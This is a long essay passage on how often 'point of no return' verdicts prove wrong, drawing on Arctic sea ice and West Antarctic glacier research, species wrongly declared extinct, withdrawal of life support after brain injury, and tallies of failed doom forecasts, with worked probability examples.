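The predicted dates were wrong. The Arctic is usually called "ice-free" when ice covers less than one million square kilometres. In 2012, the year Zwally had given, the ice set a new record low but still covered about 3.4 million. In 2016 it covered a little over 4 million. Unusual winds and clear skies had helped to melt the ice in 2007, so extrapolating from that year treated one year's unusual weather as part of the trend.

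The idea of a tipping point rested on a plausible mechanism. Ice reflects much of the sunlight that falls on it, while dark water absorbs most of it, so when ice melts, the water warms and melts more ice. If nothing opposed this feedback, one summer of very heavy melting could permanently eliminate the summer ice.

In 2011 Steffen Tietsche and colleagues used a climate model to remove all the Arctic sea ice at the beginning of July, in separate runs starting in several different years of the twenty-first century. The ocean absorbed much more heat that summer, but the ice cover typically returned within about two years to what it would have been without the removal.

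The ice came back because heat loss in autumn and winter counteracted the feedback. Open water loses heat to the cold autumn air much faster than water under ice does. Some of that heat escaped to space, and less heat flowed into the warmer Arctic from the south. New ice grows quickly because it is thin and heat escapes through it easily. Tietsche and colleagues concluded that a tipping point for summer ice was unlikely this century.

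This was one model, but other groups reached similar results by different methods. Kyle Armour and colleagues raised carbon dioxide in another model until the Arctic had no ice at any time of year, then lowered it. The ice returned along much the same path as it had retreated. Observations also fit this pattern, since partial rebounds followed several very low years, including 2007 and 2012.

Since then the loss has slowed. Mark England and colleagues reported in 2025 that September ice area had shown no statistically significant decline since 2005. There is still far less ice than in the 1980s, so the slowdown does not prove that the alarm was false. In climate models, pauses this long are fairly common even when emissions keep rising, because natural swings can hide a trend for twenty years. England and colleagues thought this one might continue for another five to ten years. The pause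 is only a delay, and it would be no more surprising if a period of fast loss followed.

So the scientists who spoke of a tipping point were probably wrong about summer ice, and those who gave near dates were certainly wrong. They may still be right that the ice will disappear. Yeon-Hee Kim and colleagues projected in 2023 that the first ice-free September could come between the 2030s and the 2050s, even if emissions are low. If people then cooled the planet, the ice should return within years, because nothing in the ice itself blocks its recovery. Otherwise, temperatures will stay high for centuries, and the ice will not return until they fall.

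### West Antarctica: undecided

On 12 May 2014 NASA announced that part of the West Antarctic ice sheet seemed to be in irreversible decline. Eric Rignot, who led the research, said its collapse "appears to be unstoppable" and that the glaciers had "passed the point of no return".

These glaciers flow into the Amundsen Sea and hold enough ice to raise the world's seas by about 1.2 metres. They rest on rock below sea level. A glacier's grounding line is where it lifts off the rock and begins to float. Using satellite radar from 1992 to 2011, Rignot and colleagues found that the grounding line had retreated 31 kilometres at the centre of Pine Island Glacier, 14 kilometres at Thwaites Glacier, and 35 kilometres at Smith and Kohler glaciers. They saw no ridge in the rock further inland that was large enough to stop the retreat.

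The retreat might sustain itself because the bed generally slopes downwards inland of these grounding lines. A retreating glacier therefore ends up in deeper water, where the ice is thicker. In a simplified theory, the flow of ice across a grounding line increases with about the 4.75th power of the ice's thickness, so if the ice is 10% thicker, about 57% more of it flows across. The glacier then loses more ice, retreats further and reaches still thicker ice. Unlike the ice loss from a warm Arctic summer, this retreat could continue after the warm water that started it had gone.

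The theory leaves out some things that slow glaciers down. Floating ice shelves hold back the ice behind them by pressing against the sides of their bays and bumps on the sea floor. Researchers have to work out whether that is enough for each glacier separately.

In the same week as Rignot's paper, Ian Joughin and colleagues published simulations of Thwaites and concluded that the early stage of a collapse had probably begun. In the simulations, the glacier added less than a quarter of a millimetre a year to sea level during this century, and rapid collapse began only after 200 to 900 years. Most people who heard about a "collapse" on the news probably imagined something quicker. The time span matters because a city with 500 years to prepare has more options than a city with 50.

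In 2023 a group of European modellers re-examined the verdict in two studies. In the first, Emily Hill and colleagues tested whether the retreat was already sustaining itself. They briefly increased the melting under the ice shelves in three models, then removed the extra melting. All round Antarctica, the grounding lines retreated slightly and then returned. If they had already been unstable, they should have kept retreating.

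In the second study, Ronja Reese and colleagues ran simulations that held the present climate constant for thousands of years. In some of them, the Amundsen Sea glaciers eventually retreated irreversibly, after 300 to 500 years at the earliest. Reese and colleagues concluded only that this "cannot be excluded".

Hansen's distinction between a tipping level and a point of no return fits these results well. The glaciers may not have reached the point of no return, since they can still recover if the water cools. But the present climate may be above their tipping level, in which case they will reach that point if the warmth lasts long enough. Solomon and colleagues found that it will last for a very long time unless people remove carbon dioxide from the air.

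The ocean near the glaciers may be even harder to control. In 2023 Kaitlin Naughten and colleagues simulated the Amundsen Sea under several emissions scenarios and found that it warmed about three times as fast this century as in the last, even when the world met its most ambitious climate target. Naughten said it looked as though we had lost control of the melting of the ice shelves over the twenty-first century. Her conclusion rests on one ocean model and covers only this century. It also concerns floating ice, which barely raises sea level by itself when it melts.

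Newer work is more worrying. Hill's first two models began with glaciers in balance, but the real glaciers are already losing ice. In 2025 Tim van den Akker and colleagues adjusted another model until it reproduced the losses that satellites measure. With the ocean held at its present temperature, Thwaites and Pine Island still collapsed in the model over the following centuries. This answers one objection to the gloomy view, but the result again comes from a single ice-sheet model and depends on how the modellers represent friction under the ice and melting beneath the shelves, neither of which anyone can measure well.

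Evidence from the past is mixed too. In 2025, David Chandler and colleagues simulated the ice sheet over the last 800,000 years and found that it had collapsed repeatedly in warm periods, and that little or no further ocean warming might make it collapse again. But Jonathan Kingslake and colleagues reported in 2018 that the ice in another part of West Antarctica had retreated well inland of its present position after the last ice age and then advanced again. The bedrock rose once it was relieved of the ice's weight, which helped the glaciers advance. Bedrock near the Amundsen Sea is rising unusually fast today, which might help the ice there recover too, though the earlier recovery took thousands of years.

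If the ice sheet collapses, it will be much harder to restore than sea ice, because snow would have to rebuild it over thousands of years. In simulations that Julius Garbe and colleagues published in 2020, West Antarctica did not regrow to its present size until the world was at least 1 °C cooler than before the industrial revolution. In this case a mechanism does block recovery, though the exact temperature again comes from one model.

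Rignot was therefore more confident in 2014 than the evidence allowed, but he may still be right. Lower emissions would probably slow the loss either way, and would help protect parts of Antarctica that are still stable.

There may also be options that Rignot did not consider. Michael Wolovick, John Moore and Bowie Keefer proposed in 2023 that engineers could anchor flexible curtains to the sea floor to keep warm water away from the glaciers. They estimated that an 80-kilometre barrier would cost $40 to $80 billion, plus $1 to $2 billion a year for maintenance, which is small compared with the cost of defending the world's coasts against an extra metre of sea. But the site is one of the most remote and stormy on Earth, and in 2025 Martin Siegert and colleagues argued that the curtains and other polar engineering schemes were neither feasible nor safe. Someone would have to test the curtains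 before counting them among the available remedies.

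## Ask whether giving up would hide the error: missing species and comatose patients

Satellites will keep measuring West Antarctica whether or not people believe its ice is doomed, so if Rignot was wrong, someone will eventually notice. But if people wrongly conclude that a rare bird is extinct or that an unconscious patient won't recover, the mistake may never be discovered. They stop searching for the bird or treating the patient, and the bird or patient may then die as a result.

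Conservationists and intensive-care doctors make such judgements often enough for researchers to try to count the mistakes.

### The Romeo error

Conservationists commit the Romeo error when they wrongly believe a species extinct and withdraw the protection that might have saved it. In Shakespeare's play, Romeo takes the drugged Juliet for dead and kills himself, and she kills herself when she wakes and finds him. According to the encyclopedia article *Romeo error*, the writer Lyall Watson used the phrase in 1974 for declaring a living person dead. The ornithologist Nigel Collar applied it to species in 1998.

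Collar's example was the Cebu flowerpecker, a small bird that lives only on the Philippine island of Cebu. People had cleared nearly all the island's forest, and experts assumed that the bird was extinct. In 1992, after 86 years without a record, ornithologists found that it had barely survived. Scheffers, Yong and colleagues (2011) report in *The World's Rediscovered Species* that, because of the assumption, few people had surveyed the remaining forest, nobody had taken steps to conserve the bird, and the last suitable patches had deteriorated further.

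The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the main international list of threatened species, now tries to prevent such mistakes. It lists a species as extinct only if there is no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died, which requires exhaustive surveys of all its known and likely habitat. Its "Possibly Extinct" label lets experts say that a species is probably gone without declaring it extinct. But *Undiscovered bird extinctions obscure the true magnitude of human-driven extinction waves* points out that a strict rule makes the extinction rate look lower than it is.

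### How many missing species turn up

Scheffers and colleagues searched almost 5,000 papers and websites and found 351 amphibians, birds and mammals that had been rediscovered since 1889, after going unseen for an average of 61 years. Experts had declared only 106 of them extinct, so only those rediscoveries proved a verdict wrong. Another 153 had not been recorded since they were first described, often because hardly anyone had looked.

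A list of rediscoveries cannot give an error rate, because it leaves out the species that stayed missing. Fisher and Blomberg (2010) included both groups in *Correlates of rediscovery and the detectability of extinction in mammals*. Of 187 mammals reported as extinct or missing since 1500, 67 (36%) had been found again. This figure is the basis for the Australian Geographic headline *A third of ‘extinct’ mammals are alive*, which needs the quotation marks because many of these animals had been reported only as missing.

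*The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* puts the rediscovery rate for mammals at about 1%, comparing four rediscovered species with 351 that died out over the past 126,000 years. That total includes mammoths and other ice-age animals, which nobody expects to find alive. A conservationist would most like to know the chance that a species is still alive after experts have searched for it properly and declared it extinct, which the 1% figure doesn't measure.

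Fisher and Blomberg also found that mammals that had suffered from habitat loss were much more likely to be wrongly classed as extinct, or to remain missing, than those that had suffered from hunting, disease or introduced predators. This did not hold for species with very small ranges. A likely reason for the difference is that a widespread animal can survive in leftover patches of forest that nobody has checked, whereas a disease or a new predator can spread from patch to patch.

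Something similar happened with plants in Centinela, an area of western Ecuador that became famous for a mass extinction after farmers cleared its forest. One of the lost plants was named *Gasteranthus extinctus*. Botanists have since found it alive, along with many of the others. *Amalophyllon miraculum (Gesneriaceae), an exceptionally small lithophilous new species* credits local landowners who kept small patches of forest, usually around waterfalls.

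Rediscovered species can still go extinct. Among those whose status is known, 86% of birds and mammals and 92% of amphibians are threatened. The greater akialoa, a Hawaiian bird, was rediscovered in 1960 and is now extinct. Guadalupe fur seals did better. According to a story retold in Australian Geographic, a fisherman quarrelled with a zoo over payment for two live seals, apparently slaughtered the rest of the colony out of spite, and died in a bar-room brawl before revealing the colony's location. In 1950 a second fisherman, on his deathbed, told a zoologist the location, and researchers found a few seals in a cave. The main population now numbers 12,000 to 15,000.

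Lindken, Anderson and colleagues found in *What factors influence the rediscovery of lost tetrapod species?* that four-limbed animals are going missing faster than people are finding them again. The rediscoveries therefore do not show that biologists have exaggerated the extinction crisis. Mongabay's *We're losing species faster than we can find them, study shows* (2024) reports that more than 800 four-limbed species have not been seen by scientists for at least ten years. Reptiles and small, nocturnal or burrowing animals tend to stay lost longest, perhaps only because they are hard to see.

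### When to stop looking

Nobody can search for ever, so conservationists need a rule for stopping that doesn't require certainty. A simple one is to make another attempt as long as

p × V > C

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, V is the value of success, and C is the cost of the attempt, including whatever else the money could have achieved. If the chance is 2%, the value 100 and the cost 1, another attempt is worth 2 and costs 1. It will probably fail, but it is worth making. An irreversibility verdict sets p to zero, and then no value is high enough to justify trying.

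Each failure lowers p. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a species survives, and that a search has a one-in-five chance of finding it if it does. The first search then has a 2% chance of success, and the later ones have less:

| Search | Chance that the species survives | Chance that this search finds it | Worth of the search, at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 2.0% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 8.2% | 1.6% | 1.6 |
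| 3 | 6.6% | 1.3% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 5.4% | 1.1% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 4.4% | 0.9% | 0.9 |

The searchers should stop after four failed searches. They would still think there was a 4.4% chance that the species survived, so they could stop without declaring it extinct. If finding it were worth 1,000 instead of 100, they should make fourteen searches.

The calculation depends on how good the searches are. Scheffers and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 5% of rediscovered mammals were in the place where they had disappeared. A team that keeps returning to the old site may therefore have much less than a one-in-five chance of finding a survivor, and its failures are weaker evidence of extinction than they seem. *Extinct or still out there?* (2017) uses a method from medicine to try to separate extinction from poor detection for 99 missing mammals. In a cancer study, some patients never relapse because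 they are cured, just as some missing species are never found because they are extinct. The method separately estimates what makes a species more likely to be extinct and what makes a living one hard to find.

The rule can also stop people too soon if a failed attempt would teach them how to do better next time.

### The Sumatran tiger

A park manager has a harder choice, because money can go either to protecting animals that may already be gone or to finding out whether they are. Chadès, McDonald-Madden and colleagues worked out the best policy for a population of Sumatran tigers in *When to stop managing or surveying cryptic threatened species* (2008). Each year the manager in their model can pay for protection, pay for a survey, or do nothing. The manager never knows for certain that the tigers are gone, so must act on a running estimate of the chance that they survive. Such a problem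 is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

*A primer on partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs)*, by Chadès, Pascal and colleagues (2021), gives the population a 10% chance of dying out in any year without protection and a 5.8% chance with it. A living population is worth 175 a year, while protection costs 19 and a survey 11. An earlier paper from the same group, *Should I Spread My Risk or Concentrate My Efforts*, by McDonald-Madden, Chadès and colleagues, estimated that a survey would detect surviving tigers 78% of the time. Without a survey, the chance of noticing them in a year was only 0.1%.

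If rangers protect the park for twelve years and nobody sees a tiger, the lack of sightings is almost no evidence that the tigers are gone. The chance that they survive is still about even, and it is that low mainly because they have had twelve years in which to die out. If the tigers are there, a thirteenth year of protection lowers their risk of extinction that year by 4.2 percentage points, so at even odds it has a 2.1% chance of saving them. In the model, a population that is alive next year is worth about 1,410 today, so that chance is worth about 30, more than the cost of 19. If the chance of survival were only 25%, protection would be worth 15, and the manager should stop paying for it. This is a rough check because it leaves out the option of a survey.

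If the manager switched to surveys after twelve years, a single survey that found nothing would lower the estimated chance of survival from about 49% to 15%, and a second would lower it to 3%.

The full solution goes through the same stages. The manager should protect the species first, survey for it once its survival is doubtful enough, and give up only after the surveys have made its survival more doubtful still. The more threatened and valuable the species, the longer the manager should protect it before surveying. In a press release from the University of Queensland (2008), Chadès said that managers should probably give up on a site if they can't find the species after seven or more years. Hugh Possingham, another team member, thought Australians should have kept protecting thylacines, or Tasmanian tigers, from shooting and baiting for at least 20 years longer than they did.

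McDonald-Madden, Chadès and colleagues (2011), in *Allocating conservation resources between areas where persistence of a species is uncertain*, later compared this policy with one that treats every unseen population as extinct. For species that are very hard to see, the second policy did up to 90% worse. The exact year to stop is less reliable than that comparison because it depends on uncertain estimates. In this paper, a threatened population with protection had a 0.33% chance of dying out in a year, compared with 5.8% in the earlier work, though the budget was also larger.

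### When a prognosis ends the treatment

A doctor's decision to give up on a patient usually can't be reversed. The article *Burying our mistakes* attributes up to 70% of deaths after acute brain injury to decisions to withhold or withdraw life support. Even before such a decision, doctors who expect a patient to do badly may not offer ventilation, monitoring of the pressure in the skull, or brain surgery that they would offer to others.

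Suppose 100 unconscious patients show a sign that doctors consider hopeless, and that ten of them would recover if treatment continued. If the doctors withdraw life support from all 100, everyone dies and the sign seems to have been right every time. If they withdraw it from 90 patients chosen at random and keep treating the other ten, on average one will recover. The sign will then appear 99% accurate in the hospital's records, when its true accuracy is 90%.

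An apparent accuracy rate therefore means little if the prediction helps cause the death that confirms it. Like King and Mertens' police captain, the doctors trust the sign more each time it seems right, and so become more willing to withdraw treatment.

The same problem affects formal tests. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, a study of people in a coma after cardiac arrest, cites research in which a guideline for predicting poor outcomes had a false-positive rate of 0% when two kinds of test agreed that the outlook was poor. That rate is reassuring only to the extent that doctors kept treating those patients. In the study's own group, doctors limited treatment early even for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was uncertain.

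The best check comes from places where law or custom prevents doctors from withdrawing life support. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* that even there, doctors may treat patients less intensively if they think treatment is useless.

### What happened to patients over a year

In 2021 Michael McCrea and colleagues reported on 362 patients with severe injuries from TRACK-TBI, a large American study of traumatic brain injury. The patients had been treated at 18 major trauma centres. Two weeks after the injury, 12% of those assessed had a favourable outcome, generously defined to include anyone who could manage alone at home for at least eight hours a day. After a year, 52% of the 271 patients with results had reached that level. Of 79 patients in a vegetative state at two weeks, 62 regained consciousness within the year.

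A doctor who judged these patients by their condition at two weeks would have been far too pessimistic about many of them. But a quarter of the severely injured group had no one-year result, and patients at leading trauma centres may do better than those elsewhere.

Most studies have followed patients for only six months, according to *Functional Recovery, Symptoms, and Quality of Life*, although smaller ones suggest that patients can improve or get worse for years. Pantelatos, Stenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Improvement in Functional Outcome from 6 to 12 Months*, found that patients often improved during that period, but that a standard outcome scale could miss the improvement. Researchers who stop at six months can therefore mistake a slow recovery for a permanent loss.

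In January 2026, Calderone, Bonanno and colleagues published *Early Functional Recovery Trajectories After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, an analysis of 9,438 people with severe injuries, which again found that recovery varied widely. But everyone in it had lived long enough to enter a rehabilitation hospital, so despite its size, the study provides no direct evidence about patients whose life support had ended in the first week.

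### Estimating recoveries that nobody could see

A simple comparison of patients whose treatment ended with those whose treatment continued would be misleading. Among the 169 patients in *Outcome in Patients with Isolated Moderate to Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, those taken off life support had worse injuries and a median age of 67, compared with 54 for the others.

In 2024 Sanders and colleagues dealt with this by matching patients within TRACK-TBI. They used age, injuries and other recorded characteristics to estimate how likely each patient was to have treatment withdrawn. They paired patients who died after withdrawal with patients who were about as likely to have treatment withdrawn but continued to receive it. They found matches for 80 of the 90 who had died.

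Of the 56 matched patients whom the researchers could follow for six months, 31 died. More than 30% of the survivors, or roughly one in seven of all 56 patients, regained at least partial independence. None of the patients from whom doctors had been most likely to withdraw treatment had regained that much independence by six months, but some had by twelve.

The numbers are small, and matching can only account for what the database contains. If doctors or families had noticed something discouraging that nobody recorded, the patients who died would have done worse than their matches. The study suggests that some of them could have recovered, but it can't identify which ones or precisely what share.

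Elmer and colleagues tried another method, for patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. They started with 2,391 adults treated at one centre in Pittsburgh between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 woke and left hospital alive, and 340 had clearly poor outcomes, either brain death or leaving hospital still unresponsive. For the other 1,431, small groups drawn from 38 international experts studied each case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if life support had continued.

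In 64% of these cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more. This sounds worse than it is, because one expert's estimate of 1% was enough to count a case. All the experts put the chance at 1% or more in 16% of cases, and at 10% or more in 18 of the 1,431 cases. The median estimate was below 1%. The paper's summary describes all 1,431 as deaths after withdrawal, but 564 of these patients died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers included them because doctors might have held back some treatment.

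The timing is more troubling, because half of the withdrawals for a poor neurological outlook came within about 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, while a quarter of the patients who woke took longer than 91 hours.

The experts may also have been biased, because they knew that these patients had died and had trained in hospitals where withdrawing life support hides mistakes. When the researchers slipped in 30 cases of people who had in fact recovered, the experts typically rated their chances above 50%, which is encouraging, but nobody can run the same test on the patients who died. The share of good outcomes in the whole group would be 26% if none of the 1,431 could have recovered and 86% if all of them could have. The true figure is probably much closer to 26%, but the hospital's records alone cannot show how close.

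### The cost of never giving up

Never giving up also does harm. Chadès said in 2008 that people have often found supposedly extinct species by accident, but that managers may still be paying to protect at least as many species that are probably gone. A researcher named Martin told The Wildlife Society that the top four mammals on one international priority list had not been seen in decades. They were two Indonesian echidnas, a New Zealand bat and the Chinese river dolphin. Martin argued that removing lost species from the list would free money for rhinos and pangolins.

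That is a strong argument, but such lists are hard to shorten safely. In 2023, camera traps in Indonesia filmed Attenborough's long-beaked echidna, which scientists had last recorded in 1961.

Patients can also survive into a life they would not have wanted. *Correlating Various Clinical Outcomes and Associated Dispositions* reports that five years after a moderate or severe brain injury, 57% of survivors are still moderately or severely disabled and 12% live in nursing homes or other institutions. Elmer and colleagues accept that a family can rightly choose to end treatment even when recovery is possible. But relatives face a different decision when they are told there is no chance of recovery than when they are told there is a 5% chance, probably with serious disability.

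Conservationists who stop spending heavily on a species can still leave a few camera traps running in case they were wrong. Doctors have no similar way to discover a mistake once a patient has died, so they have to gather the evidence beforehand by waiting longer and testing every patient the same way. Some researchers have written such rules into their studies, but Elmer and colleagues note that doctors often withdrew treatment early anyway.

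## Decide how much the record of failed verdicts should count

Nobody keeps a register of everything that people have declared doomed, so anyone estimating how often such declarations fail has to use lists compiled for another purpose.

The best-known list is in Rode and Fischbeck's *Apocalypse now?* (2021), which examined 79 public predictions of climate catastrophe, the oldest from around the first Earth Day in 1970. Their university's press release, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), reports that 48 of these had expired by the end of 2020 and that all 48 were wrong. The average time to the predicted catastrophe also barely changed, from 22 years in the 11 predictions made before 2000 to 21 years in the 68 later ones.

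### Dates for disaster and dates for action

A score of 48 out of 48 may not settle the matter, because some predictions give the date of the catastrophe and others give the last date for preventing it. AgWeb's *Doomsday Addiction*, a collection of failed predictions on a farming news site, includes both.

In 1982 Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, spoke of devastation within 20 years "as complete, as irreversible as any nuclear holocaust". Nothing like that had happened by 2002, so the forecast failed, at least as AgWeb quotes it. (A shortened quotation can lose a condition, as Carter's farewell address did.)

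In 1989 another UN official, Noel Brown, said that rising seas could wipe out entire nations if the world did not reverse the warming trend by 2000. The year 2000 was his deadline for reversing the trend, and the flooding would have come later, though AgWeb treats his statement as a prediction of ruin within 11 years. The warming trend was not reversed and the nations still exist, but that doesn't show whether it was too late to save them after 2000. Refuting Brown would require showing that action after 2000 could still save them, which depends on sea walls, ice sheets and later emissions.

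The press release says that Prince Charles, now King Charles III, repeatedly made failed forecasts. But it also reports that he warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" only if people failed to act, so the lack of a collapse by his deadline did not refute him either. The stronger objection is that he set a new deadline when the old one passed. If the first date had been a true point of no return, it would have been too late to prevent the collapse by the second. Anyone who extends a deadline admits that the earlier one was wrong, unless they have also adopted a less ambitious goal, such as limiting warming to 2 °C instead of 1.5 °C.

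The release counts all the expired predictions as failures. If a third of them were really deadlines for action, 32 forecasts of catastrophe would have failed and 16 predictions would be undecided.

How much this record should count also depends on how the predictions were found. Rode and Fischbeck (2019) compiled the data in *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* from online sources and internet searches. Such searches tend to find predictions that people still quote, and people enjoy quoting the bad ones. Predictions that admitted no uncertainty about their date also had more search results. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts and other speakers in fewer than half, so the most cautious forecasters were probably the hardest to find.

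The study was about how extreme forecasts affect public trust, so it was right to look at conspicuous failures, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often experts are wrong.

### How often experts' certainties fail

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided this problem by recording forecasts before the outcomes were known. Over about twenty years, he collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics. According to Leonard Mlodinow's New York Times review of *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015), about 15% of the events that experts said had little or no chance of happening did happen, and about 27% of the events they called sure things did not.

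The questions Collins describes in *Expert Political Judgment* each had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or gaining strength at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them. Somebody who knew nothing could give each outcome a third of the points, and the experts barely did better than that overall. This is the source of the joke that experts are no more accurate than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Tetlock and Gardner complain that the joke goes further than the research. Experts beat chance on many questions, especially when they looked only a year ahead, but their accuracy fell to chance when they looked three to five years ahead.

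Both of Tetlock's figures are relevant to irreversibility verdicts, because declaring a disaster irreversible is like calling it a "sure thing" and giving every remedy "little or no chance". If these verdicts failed at the same rates, between 73% and 85% of them would hold, which is well short of certainty but far more than 0 out of 48.

Tetlock's figures don't apply exactly to declared points of no return. His experts were mostly forecasting the next few years, and they could call an election result certain without claiming that nobody could change it. Declaring a point of no return requires that extra claim, so these verdicts probably fail more often.

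The mathematics of scoring forecasts also gives experts a reason not to claim certainty. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, use a rule under which a forecaster who gives an event the probability *f* receives a penalty of −ln(*f*) if it happens and −ln(1 − *f*) if it doesn't:

| Forecast | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not |
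|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite |

A forecaster who goes from 99% to 100% improves their score by a hundredth of a point if they are right and suffers, in the paper's words, "a loss of all credibility for eternity" if they are wrong. Someone who says "almost certainly too late" instead of "certainly too late" therefore loses very little.

The same paper tests whether experts lean towards alarm. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked small groups of forecasters about the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 he could score all the answers. Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 questions about countries openly acquiring nuclear weapons and 9 of the 40 about changes to national borders. The forecasters had overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons but underestimated border changes.

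Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers they study, because doing so makes their work seem more important. The nuclear specialists exaggerated less than the other forecasters and were more accurate. With only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, this can't show that experts never raise false alarms, but it is evidence against discounting every expert warning.

### Verdicts that held

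A fair count has to include the verdicts that turned out to be right, which are harder to find because there is little demand for lists of them.

The most famous of these verdicts is probably Edward Grey's. On the evening of 3 August 1914, the British foreign secretary watched the street lamps from his office window and told a friend that the lamps were going out all over Europe and that "we shall not see them lit again in our life-time". Britain entered the First World War the next day. Grey died in 1933, a few months after Hitler came to power, so it is hard to call him wrong. But his remark is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because he named no outcome that an opponent could check, and we know of it from a memoir he published in 1925, when he knew how the war had gone.

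People who offered reassurance in 1914 did much worse. In *Future Babble*, Gardner recalls writers who declared that great powers would no longer fight each other, shortly before war broke out. The journalist H. N. Brailsford, for example, wrote that year that he expected no more wars among the six great powers.

The baiji, the Chinese river dolphin that Martin wanted to take off the conservation priority list, is a clearer case. In late 2006 an international team searched the Yangtze for six weeks in two boats, watching and listening with underwater microphones, and found none. Samuel Turvey and colleagues concluded in 2007 that the species was probably extinct. People have reported sightings since, but nobody has confirmed one. Dolphins have to come up to breathe, and a river is far easier to cover than scattered patches of forest, so failing to find any baiji was stronger evidence of extinction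 than failing to find a small forest bird would have been.

A verdict about asbestos also held. In 1995 the epidemiologist Julian Peto and colleagues warned that deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, would keep rising among British men for about 25 years, because the men had already inhaled the fibres and no ban could remove them. Peto's team expected deaths to peak at between 2,700 and 3,300 a year around 2020. Deaths levelled off during the 2010s at around 2,000 a year, so the team overestimated the number but was right that thousands of men would die whatever anyone then did.

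Northern cod are harder to classify. When Canada closed the fishery off Newfoundland in July 1992, the government expected the stock to recover enough for it to reopen in two years. That reassuring prediction is the one that clearly failed. The fishery stayed shut for 32 years, apart from some small, limited fisheries, and a pessimist who called the collapse permanent would have looked right for three decades. The government ended the closure in June 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, compared with a catch of about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. Scientists had recently revised their estimate of how small the stock could get before it was in critical condition, so even the reopening did not reflect a simple recovery.

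The decisive harm had already happened in the dolphin and asbestos cases, unlike in the famine forecasts. The last dolphins had probably died, and the men had breathed in the fibres, so neither verdict depended on guessing what farmers or governments would do over the next ten years. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a verdict deserves more trust when it only describes damage already done than when it also predicts human behaviour.

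### Why a list of failures has no error rate

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for false alarms in a different way from Rode and Fischbeck and reached nearly the opposite result. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, they reviewed 88 cases in which critics had accused regulators of acting on a minor or nonexistent danger, and judged only four to be real false alarms.

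The European Environment Agency had a similar experience with a report on early warnings. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* says that the agency looked for precautions that had later proved unnecessary and found none strong enough to include. The agency suggested that researchers might one day examine the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000. As a result, most of the agency's cases were warnings that people had ignored, as Hansen and Tickner acknowledge in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

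Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count false alarms but objected to Hansen and colleagues' method. He thought they had used questionable criteria to label very uncertain risks as "real", even where nobody had shown any harm. This is a serious objection because if a regulator bans a chemical and nobody ever finds out whether it was dangerous, the case is neither a false alarm by a strict definition nor a vindication of the ban.

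Rode and Fischbeck found that all 48 expired alarms were wrong, while Hansen and colleagues found that only 4 of 88 supposed false alarms were actually false. These figures don't estimate the same error rate. Rode and Fischbeck started with predictions so extreme that, if the worst had come true, nobody would have been left to study them. Hansen and colleagues started with claims that regulators had raised false alarms, and accepted only those that the evidence supported.

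If people judge forecasts only by the disasters that happened, "predicting a disaster every time becomes a worthwhile strategy", as the statistician Sebastian Lerch put it in Solar Daily. Lerch and his colleague Tilmann Gneiting call this the forecaster's dilemma. Judging forecasts only by the disasters that didn't happen creates the opposite problem, because people who never predicted a disaster will have a perfect record.

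As with the missing mammals, an error rate has to count the verdicts that held as well as those that failed. Deciding how much a new verdict should change anyone's mind also requires knowing how often experts looked at a situation and did *not* declare it hopeless. Nobody has collected those cases, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since doctors and ecologists seldom issue a statement when they see nothing hopeless.

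### A worked example

As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that experts examine 1,000 bad situations, 10% of which are sealed, meaning that nobody can prevent the outcome. The experts say "sealed" in 60% of the sealed situations and in 10% of the others.

- Of the 100 sealed situations, they declare 60 sealed and miss 40.
- Of the 900 open situations, they wrongly declare 90 sealed.

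That makes 150 verdicts, of which 60, or 40%, are right. A critic could accurately cite the other 90 as failures, but a reader who hears one of these verdicts should still become much more worried, because it raises the chance that the situation is irreversible from 10% to 40%. If the experts say nothing, the chance falls to 40 out of 850, or about 5%.

A source can therefore be wrong more often than right and still be worth listening to. For example, most people who receive a tornado warning never see a tornado, but they would be foolish to ignore the warning.

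The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Situations that are really sealed | "Sealed" said of sealed situations | "Sealed" said of open situations | Chance that a verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| 1% | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 72% |
| 10% | 60% | 2% | 77% |
| 10% | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| 10% | 60% | 60% | 10% |

In the last row, the experts declare doom equally often whether or not it is coming, so their verdicts give no reason to change the initial estimate of its probability. Some forecasters may be like this. Ehrlich had been predicting environmental collapse since 1970, sometimes with what he called "near certainty", so people learned little from one more such prediction.

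The table also shows how much a good record of failures could lower confidence in the next verdict. If a critic showed that experts in some field raise false alarms in 30% of open situations, rather than the 10% everyone had assumed, the chance that their next verdict is right would fall from 40% to 18%. But the critic would have to know how many open situations there were, because a book listing 90 false alarms could be drawn from 900 open situations, a rate of 10%, or from 300, a rate of 30%.

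How much the record should count also depends on the share of situations that are really irreversible, which varies enormously by subject. The share is high for species that nobody has seen after several thorough searches and was evidently low for national food supplies in the 1960s, so an average of the two would apply to neither.

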